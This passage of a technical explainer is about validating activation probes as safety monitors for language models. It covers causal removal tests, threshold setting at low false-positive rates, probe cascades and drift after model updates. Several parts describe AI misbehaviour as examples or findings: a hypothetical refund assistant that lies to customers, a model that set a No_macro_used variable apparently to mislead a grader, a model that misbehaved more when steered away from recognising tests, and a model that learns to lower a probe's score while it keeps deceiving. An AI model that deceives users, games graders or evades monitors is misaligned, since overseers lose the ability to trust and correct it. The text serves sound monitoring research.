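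A low-loss probe is enough to establish the first condition. To test use, Harding requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for all other properties unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. A probe is plausible if it could stand in for the way the later layers read the property, so the plausible probes are close to what earlier sections called the model's family. Nobody knows exactly which probes are plausible, and Harding treats this as an open problem.

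Harding's test for misrepresentation edits the activations towards the correct value. Suppose BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, an edit that makes the probes read "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

The same test could help separate lies from errors. Suppose a customer's record allows a refund but the assistant says it doesn't. The label "contradicts the record" applies whether the reply is a lie or an error. If layer 20 represents the record incorrectly, the assistant has made an error, and correcting that component should make the reply true. If layer 20 already represents the record correctly, there is nothing to correct, and a lie becomes more likely.

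*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts close equivalents of the first two conditions but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. A safety team can run the correction test whichever definition is right, but it should relax one part of the use condition. An assistant that uses its knowledge of a contradiction to mislead customers would behave better without that knowledge, so any change in behaviour should count as evidence of use.

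### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains one linear probe after another:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that this probe reads from every activation vector.
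3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe's accuracy is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

For a probe with a single weight vector w, the second step replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w·h = 4 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe now computes 1 − 1 = 0, and the result is also 0 for every other edited vector. The method is named after the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with w is 0. One round is often not enough because a new probe may detect the property along another direction.

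The researchers then passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer. They used two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any removal of that size does. The second added the property's correct label back to the edited activations and retrained the output layer. If word prediction recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

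The table gives their results for BERT's final layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly on the data for the first three properties and 94.0% on the data for the others. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed | Words correct, label restored |
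|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

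The probe identified the ends of phrases well above chance, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Restoring the label raised accuracy to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, because the label and the retraining add 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

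For dependency labels, the test is close to useless. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and removing that many random directions was enough to reduce word prediction accuracy to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but INLP lowered accuracy only five points further, which is weak evidence for this. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal.

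Hiding the word also weakens the conclusion about phrase ends. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, a small loss but larger than the drop to 57.3% from removing random directions. Removing phrase ends had the largest effect at layer 6 rather than the final layer. A finding that a model does not use a property therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

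An average can also obscure a large effect on a few cases. With the word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns, but from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. In one example, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". If only a few of the refund assistant's replies are false, the company should measure the effect on those replies separately.

### Why a removal test can give the wrong answer

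A removal test can miss real use when the edit is incomplete. INLP removes only what linear probes can find, so in the XOR example it would leave the contradiction where later layers could still use it. For the same reason, Elazar and colleagues overstate their case when they say that a model cannot use a property that their probe reads no better than chance.

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. After the researchers removed the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. A model may also hold a second copy of the information at another token, which the edit does not reach.

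The opposite error occurs when an edit removes more than the team intended. If customers are usually angry in the conversations that end in false replies, the directions that INLP removes may encode anger as well as the contradiction. False replies could then become rarer because the edit removed information about anger. The control that restores the label does not rule this out, because the retrained output layer could make up for the damage even if the edit had removed several properties.

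*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful edit can avoid the first error but makes the second more likely. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both errors with validation probes, which are trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit.

Completeness measures how far the edit changed the target property as intended. Let P be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit, and P* the probabilities it should give. The distance δ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the edit is meant to replace one value with another, such as "singular" with "plural", P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and

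completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*).

If the edit is meant to remove a property with k possible values, P* gives each value a probability of 1/k, and

completeness = 1 − k / (k − 1) × δ(P, P*).

Selectivity here means something different from the selectivity of a probe on a control task. It measures how little the edit changed another property. With Q as the validation probe's probabilities for that property,

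selectivity = 1 − δ(Q after, Q before) / m,

where m is the larger of the highest probability in "Q before" and 1 minus the lowest. It is the largest change that was possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either score is low. Doing nothing at all has perfect selectivity but, if the property was clearly readable, almost no completeness.

Suppose the refund team removes the contradiction, and a validation probe then gives it a probability of 0.70 instead of the intended 0.50. The distance is 0.20 and k is 2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60. If the probability that the customer is angry falls from 0.80 to 0.65 at the same time, selectivity is 1 − 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.81, and reliability is 0.69.

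Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb must agree with "boy", so they edited the grammatical number of the subject and checked whether the number of the nearer noun, "keys", stayed the same. The table gives each method's scores in the final layer, at the strength at which that method was most reliable.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
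|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear, replaces its value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, replaces its value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, but instead of erasing the property, it moves the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep does better because its edited activations resemble ones BERT could produce on real text. Changing "singular" to "plural" corresponds to writing "boys" for "boy", whereas erasing number corresponds to no English sentence, since every subject has a number. The validation probes were not trained on activations without number, so INLP's low completeness may partly reflect the probes' errors. The refund team would therefore do better to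 make the activations of a contradictory reply look like those of a consistent one than to erase the information about whether the reply is contradictory.

These scores have limits as a quality check. Selectivity covers only the properties researchers choose to test, and here they tested one. The ranking of methods also depended on the layer, with nonlinear edits more reliable than AlterRep in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, but the nonlinear methods had their largest effects at edit strengths where selectivity had fallen, so a large change in behaviour can come from damage to other properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B, and the editing method it proposes scored perfectly on completeness.

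### Evidence from current models

In the best-documented recent test of a safety-related probe, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements incorrectly. A linear probe at layer 20 still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers between "True" and "False", which shows that the model does use that direction.

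They then used a sparse autoencoder to investigate which parts of the direction were responsible. It split the activations into 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ on a given input. The probe's score is roughly the sum of fᵢ (w·dᵢ). The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" responded to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

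To remove a feature, they subtracted fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken the model. The gap narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

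The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive on any given statement, so removing them changes almost nothing. The probe-only features, chosen only for their alignment with the probe, are a better control. Removing 16 of them took out more than twice as much of the activations, measured by length, as removing 16 shared features did, but flipped half as many answers.

Probe scores have some connection to causes, despite the paper's title. When the researchers chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, which takes into account how active the features were, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The researchers could not identify the features that matter from the probe's weights alone.

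A direction can pass a removal test even if the probe relies partly on something the model doesn't use. Suppose layer 20 of the refund assistant holds a number g, which later layers use to produce false replies, and a by-product t, which they don't use. In the training data, both are 1 for every false reply and 0 for every honest one. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight, so its score might be 4g + 4t − 4. Removing its direction, (1, 1), changes the activations for a false reply from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The false replies stop because g is now 0, although half of the probe's weight is on t.

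Removing 16 shared features from Gemma changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of causal control. But Gemma had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, so the rates of change were 12% and 4%, a much smaller contrast than the counts suggest. The edit also pushes answers towards "False" whether or not the statement is true. The result therefore shows that Gemma's answers respond to these features, but it is weaker evidence that Gemma uses them to tell true statements from false ones. The edit did not make Gemma more honest either, since its share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

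Different interventions can disagree about the same model. As part of their eleven-gate contract, Li and colleagues compared three:

- Steering adds the probe's direction to the activations.
- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if activations from another prompt replaced the current ones.
- One-dimensional distributed alignment search looks for a single direction along which swapping values between prompts changes the output as intended.

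The contract requires every pair of methods to agree on which prompts show large effects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.6. All four model families failed this requirement. Steering and alignment search correlated with each other at 0.44 to 0.80, but attribution patching correlated with the other two at only −0.20 to 0.05.

Despite this failure, the models may still use what the probes read. Attribution patching is an approximation, and the 0.6 threshold is uncalibrated because nobody has measured how often methods agree when a property is in use. The better agreement between steering and alignment search is not strong evidence of use, because both are linear methods and may share errors. The result does mean that a company could get a different answer by choosing a different method, so it should name the method before running the test.

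AI companies have begun to report such tests. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes steering an early version away from three directions related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be being tested. Each direction was the difference between activations on matched prompts with and without a concept, such as being monitored. For comparison, the researchers steered with directions from harmless pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These directions are a stronger control than random ones because they also encode a real difference in meaning.

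Steering the model away from evaluation awareness made it mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Most of the increase was in cooperation with human misuse, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is evidence that the directions influence some safety-relevant behaviour, so good behaviour in a test may partly depend on the model recognising the test.

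The same system card includes readouts without such evidence. In one training task, the model used macros after being told not to, then defined an unused variable called No_macro_used and set it to True. A tool that translates activations into words described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote that it was one. Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected the model's output.

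If steering a model by adding a direction produces false replies, the direction can cause them. The model may still produce its ordinary false replies without using that direction. Removing the direction tests whether those replies depend on it, so showing that the model uses the direction requires removal or replacement as well as steering.

A team must also intervene with the same direction that its monitor uses. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with a simpler direction, the average activation for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of averages was better at steering. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also come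 well before the best layer for detection. If the refund team detects with one direction and steers with another, its steering results are weak evidence about the monitor.

### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

A monitor has to predict behaviour, and prediction does not require use. Doctors diagnose measles from a rash, although the rash does not cause the infection and covering it up cures nobody. In the same way, an activation pattern that no later layer reads can reveal what the model is about to do, as long as whatever produces the behaviour also produces the pattern. The probe that Li and colleagues trained to predict unsafe responses worked well on Llama, although nobody has shown that Llama uses what it reads. (The three interventions that disagreed concerned their earlier probes.)

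Evidence that the model uses a component is not enough to predict its replies either. Suppose a component, when active, raises the chance of a false reply from 1% to 5%. Removing it would prevent four fifths of the false replies in those conversations, so its causal effect is large. But if a monitor flagged every conversation in which the component was active, 95% of its flags would be false alarms.

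Requiring a removal test would also lead companies to reject some working monitors, because a faulty edit can make the test miss real use.

The best argument for causal evidence is that a readout the model does not depend on can stop tracking the behaviour. In the example with g and t, suppose the company retrains the assistant and t becomes 0 on every reply. The assistant's behaviour stays the same because later layers do not use t. A probe that reads only t now gives every reply the same score, so it detects nothing. The probe that reads both now scores a false reply 0 instead of 4, so it misses the reply if the threshold is 2. A probe that reads only g works as before.

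Training has no particular tendency to destroy t, but it can change t without hurting the model's performance, for example when the weights that compute t also serve another purpose. The danger is greater if the company trains the assistant to keep the probe's score low, because the assistant can then lower the score by changing t alone and go on making false statements. If the probe reads g instead, lowering the score interferes with the process that produces the false statements.

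New kinds of input can break the link too. A patient who takes a fever-reducing drug may still have an infection that a thermometer no longer reveals. If t marks the formal tone that the assistant usually uses when it denies a refund, a customer who asks for casual replies could remove the mark without making the assistant any more honest.

A probe is more likely to keep working after retraining if the model uses what the probe reads, but this is not guaranteed. Retraining could give the assistant a second way to produce false replies, one that doesn't use g. It could also rotate the activations, so that the model still uses g but represents it along a direction the old probe does not read. In either case, a probe that passed a removal test before retraining would miss the false replies.

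Whether the company needs the test therefore depends on what it wants to certify. If it certifies only that the probe predicts false replies from the current assistant, on conversations like those in the test, held-out predictions are the right evidence and a removal test is optional. If it certifies that the assistant recognised the contradiction and acted on it, it needs an intervention, because that claim is about what caused the reply. It also needs an intervention if it plans to steer the assistant or erase the probe's direction to prevent false replies.

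When a monitor must keep working after retraining, causal evidence matters more if the company can't easily test the probe's predictions again. The refund company can measure any drift directly by collecting and labeling a few hundred new transcripts after each update. A company that monitors for sabotage may have no confirmed cases from its new model, only staged ones that may not resemble real sabotage. Evidence that the model depends on what the probe reads gives that company some reason to expect the probe to work beyond the staged cases. If repeated interventions find no such dependence, the company should be more cautious about the probe.

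## Setting a threshold and keeping the monitor valid in deployment

A probe becomes a monitor when a company chooses the score at which the probe raises a flag and decides what happens next. Neither V-information nor AUROC depends on this threshold, and both are poor guides when the company is looking for something rare.

If one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, the label's entropy is

H(Y) = 0.0001 × log₂(10,000) + 0.9999 × log₂(1 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

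per interaction, so even a perfect probe extracts only 0.0015 bits. The smallness of the number is not the main trouble, since a million interactions still hold about 1,470 bits. Average bits are the wrong scale because they merge missed harm and false alarms into one figure, and the two cost a company very different amounts.

The table compares two hypothetical monitors on a million interactions, 100 of them harmful. Recall is the share of harmful interactions a monitor flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

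| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| True alarms | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 33% |
| Information in the flag (bits per interaction) | 0.00055 | 0.00055 |

Measured in bits, the monitors are equal. But Monitor A gives reviewers 10,089 cases to read and misses 10 harmful ones, while Monitor B gives them 150 and misses 50. For a base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

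precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For half of Monitor A's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one harmless interaction in 11,000. The absence of a flag reduces the risk of harm to a tenth of its original level, since only 10 of the 989,911 interactions that Monitor A leaves unflagged are harmful, or about one in 99,000.

A high AUROC can hide the problem too. If every harmful interaction scores higher than 99% of harmless ones but lower than the other 1%, the AUROC is 0.99, yet the monitor catches no harmful interactions at any false-positive rate below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore plot recall against the logarithm of the false-positive rate, from 0.1% to 10%, and score their probes by the area under that curve.

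### Setting a threshold on ordinary traffic

The false-positive rate depends only on harmless interactions, and a company has plenty of those. It can score 10,000 ordinary conversations and set the threshold at the hundredth-highest score, which flags 1% of them. If harm is as rare as one in 10,000, the sample doesn't need labels, because only about one of the 100 flagged conversations could be harmful. With a target of 0.01%, only one conversation would be flagged and it could be the harmful one, so someone should read the highest-scoring conversations before setting the threshold.

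Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how large the sample must be. Suppose the company takes m independent harmless cases and flags only scores above the highest of them. The true false-positive rate can exceed α only if none of the m cases fell in the top α of harmless scores, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. Keeping that below 5% requires

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α),

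which is 59 cases for a false-positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. One of Gao's monitors, for an agent that operates business software, had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold even for 10%.

The company must also decide what counts as one case. An agent may take many steps in a task, and the monitor can raise a false alarm at each one. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% per step and the steps are independent, a harmless task of ten steps raises at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. When a single alarm interrupts the whole task, the company should take the highest score from each harmless task and use those scores to set the threshold.

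Gao followed this rule in a test of whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. At a threshold for 5% false alarms over ten attempts at the same task, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Grouping ten attempts makes the threshold strict, so a system that tries each task once would need its own test. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, gave false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless test cases. Those cases differed from the ones Gao used to set the thresholds, and live traffic may likewise differ from any sample a company has saved.

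Coarse scores cause a smaller problem when a company compares monitors at the same threshold. Alfano and colleagues had the language model Kimi K3 rate conversations in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Many scores were tied, and at a limit of 1% it flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless conversations, though the limit allowed 38. A monitor with finer scores could have used all 38 and perhaps caught more harmful conversations.

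Recall is harder to establish because it requires confirmed harmful cases. If a company has 20 such cases and its monitor catches all of them, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 86%.

A company that can weigh how bad each kind of error is may prefer the threshold with the lowest expected loss. In setting thresholds for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues gave a percentage point of false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed-attack rate. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a point of false-alarm rate would cover about 10,000 times as many requests as a point of missed-attack rate, so one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

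### Recall at a false-positive rate of 1%

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports one of the strongest results on deception. The probe separated deceptive responses from control responses with an AUROC above 0.998, as Shire and Kim (2026) recount in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the controls, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive responses on one dataset. In the example of a million interactions, a recall of 96% would mean 96 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, even if the labels mark real deception, which is often in doubt.

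*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is about conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Its main probe is an attention probe on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe takes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights learned from the training data. The researchers trained it on conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested it on six other datasets, most of them real conversations or medical records. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best monitor based on a language model caught 55%.

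High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than attacks. If they make up one conversation in 100, a recall of 43% gives a precision of 30%, which human reviewers could work with. The researchers nevertheless conclude that neither the probe nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. The probe also made some crude mistakes. For example, it rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Its performance improved with as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting.

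### When to pass a case to a costlier monitor

A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a better one checks its flags. In such a cascade, the probe reads everything and passes some cases to a second monitor, usually a language model. Cunningham and colleagues give the cost as

total cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the second monitor,

where f is the share of harmless interactions that the probe passes on. If the probe adds 0.1% to the computation of the guarded model, the second monitor adds 25% when it reads everything, and f is 1%, the cascade adds 0.35%. In their tests, the best cascades cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

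The second monitor can remove false alarms, but it can't catch harmful cases that the probe missed. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful cases it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. Monitor A's 10,089 flags are then reduced to about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, and precision rises from 0.9% to 46%. However, a harmless conversation that triggers the probe, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, may also trigger the second monitor. If the second monitor wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless cases, 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is 8%. The company therefore has to measure the second monitor's errors on the cases that the probe flags, because its error rate on ordinary traffic will be misleadingly low.

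In a cascade, the probe's threshold should be low because the second classifier never receives what the probe misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a trial of such a system, run alongside the live service on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The linear probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The complete system refused 0.05% of traffic and added 3.5% to the computation. If one interaction in 10,000 was harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals could have been correct.

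A cascade can also let the probe decide the clear cases at both ends of its score range. In the version Kramár and colleagues use, the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash judged 8% of prompts, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* sends the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a second monitor that uses more compute, then averages the two monitors' scores. This works on the paper's test sets because half of their conversations are high-stakes, so the median lies where the two classes meet. In ordinary traffic, the median conversation is clearly harmless, so the same rule would run the second monitor on harmless conversations and might leave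 the doubtful ones to the probe.

### Short prompts, long prompts and pooling

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes on short prompts and tested them on both short prompts and very long ones of up to about a million tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. The table gives results for five probes. Pooling is the rule that combines the information from all tokens into one score.

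| Probe | Pooling | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms, long ordinary prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear | Highest value of a moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention | Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention | Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
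| Attention, trained on long prompts too | Weighted average over all tokens | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The two linear probes had the same training and differed only in their pooling at run time. Changing the pooling made little difference on short prompts, but on long ones it cut the share of attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, because averaging no longer diluted a short request.

Taking the highest value has the opposite weakness, because a long harmless prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. Suppose each token of a harmless prompt independently has a one in ten million chance of crossing the threshold. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then raises a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 8.6% of the time. A company that sets the threshold on short conversations will get more false alarms than it planned for as conversations grow longer.

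Usable information therefore depends on the pooling rule and the input distribution as well as on the type of classifier. The last row of the table shows why the distribution matters separately. The attention probe that missed 87.9% of long attacks used the same pooling as the one that missed 1.3%, so probes of this type could extract the information from long prompts, but training on short prompts had not produced one that did. Training that included long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone. The probe with the ten-token window needed only short training prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments because it did significantly better than the older designs, and a variant with a slightly lower overall error had a much wider margin of uncertainty.

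Even that probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security and missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 21% of the disguised attacks but raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless questions.

### After a model update

Companies update their models often, and a probe trained on the old version may misclassify the new version's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and refusal in two open models. Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve kinds of update to the models, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, label, update, layer and training sample.

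The outcome depended mostly on the kind of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of combinations and never took it below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of combinations and took it below 0.70 in 14%. Probes for private data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

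The new model's activations usually still contained the information. In a sample of cases, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the old probes had failed because the direction they read no longer matched the new activations. Duan's remedy needs no labels. The company runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the old probe the mapped activations. In a separate test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it, though the standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

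A threshold can stop working even when the AUROC is stable. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the scores keep their order and the AUROC therefore stays the same, but the threshold now flags 9.2% of harmless prompts.

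Shire and Kim found such shifts in publicly released models. In 18 tests, each combining one model update with one dataset, they set thresholds at a false-positive rate of 1% and then measured the rate on the updated model. The rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 false alarms per million interactions to 151,000. An update to one of Mistral's chat models lowered the rate instead, and recall fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so a company that checked Duan's AUROC criteria would have found nothing wrong in any of them.

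Their remedy is to keep a fixed set of harmless prompts, score them on the updated model and reset the threshold. In the nine tests of the study's first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. A company that repairs a probe by mapping the activations, as Duan proposes, must still reset the threshold. With one of the two kinds of map that Shire and Kim tried, the old threshold's false-positive rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. The company must also score its labelled harmful cases again to measure recall at the new threshold.

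### Numerical differences and other models

The same weights can give slightly different activations on different computing set-ups, because computers round their calculations differently depending on the number format and how many requests they process together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect with 768 probes on three models.

When the probe read the prompt, only 0.076% of its verdicts changed between set-ups. More changed when it read text the model had generated, because a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed. The rate was 12.9% where the generated texts had diverged and 0.15% where they matched, so the probe was mostly responding to a real difference in the text.

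Accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points at that token, because about as many verdicts became correct as became incorrect. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often two set-ups agree on individual cases. A company can also use software that makes generation independent of how many requests run together, or run the finished text through the model again in a fixed set-up before probing it. These tests used film reviews and text messages. Khatri expects more verdicts to change in safety monitors, which work at low false-positive rates and on harder cases.

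An ordinary probe cannot simply move to a different model, because the two models' activations may differ in length and in what each number represents. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the activations with a description that any model can supply. They choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and run them through each model. For a new input with activations u, collected from all layers, they compute the angle to the activations v of each anchor,

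arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

and train the probe on the list of angles. With 600 anchors the list has 600 entries on every model, so the same probe can read all of them without labels from the new model.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above 0.5 that the same kind of probe achieved on the model it was trained on. For unsafe replies, the average AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. Recall at a false-positive rate of 10% fell more.

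Some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes for whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was present in a form the transferred probe could not use. Transferring a probe can save a company much of the work of building a monitor for a new model, but the old certificate does not apply to the new model. The company needs at least some labelled cases from the new model to check whether the transfer worked.

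None of the scores discussed so far guarantees that a probe will work when someone alters the activations to defeat it, as tests by Li and colleagues confirm.

### What a certificate should record

Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor should specify eight things: the property it predicts, the information available to a rival monitor, what counts as the same case, when the probe reads the activations, the unit that an alarm interrupts, the baseline, the calibration of the threshold, and the cost. If any of these changes, the result needs new evidence or an argument that it still applies. The table condenses them, with invented entries for the refund assistant.

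| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Prediction: flagged conversations are more likely to contain a reply that contradicts the customer's record. No claim about intent, or about whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| Model version | Exact weights, system prompt, number format and serving software |
| Probe family | Logistic regression on layer 20 of 40, with the highest average over any ten-token window; the weights of the deployed probe |
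| Data | 1,600 training transcripts; 200 new false replies and 10,000 ordinary conversations for testing, with their dates and lengths; the labelling rule and its error rate |
| Baselines | A text classifier trained on the same labels, response length, and the model's own answer to a direct question, all at the same false-positive rate |
| Threshold | Flags 1% of ordinary conversations and catches 124 of the 200 false replies (62%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 69%); flagged conversations go to a language model |
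| Expiry | Any change to the model version; a marked change in the length or subject of conversations; a flag rate on stored harmless conversations outside 0.5% to 2%; otherwise six months |

The threshold entry should also convert these rates into counts at the expected base rate. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a false reply, a million conversations produce 620 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 6% of flags are correct. The other 380 false replies go unflagged, which matters to anyone who treats an unflagged conversation as safe.

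The expiry entry needs triggers as well as a date, because an update may arrive the day after the company signs the certificate. When a trigger fires, the company can check the false-positive rate within hours by rescoring its stored conversations. It can also rescore the 200 old false replies, but an updated assistant may produce different kinds of false replies, so the 62% figure remains unconfirmed until the company collects and labels new ones.
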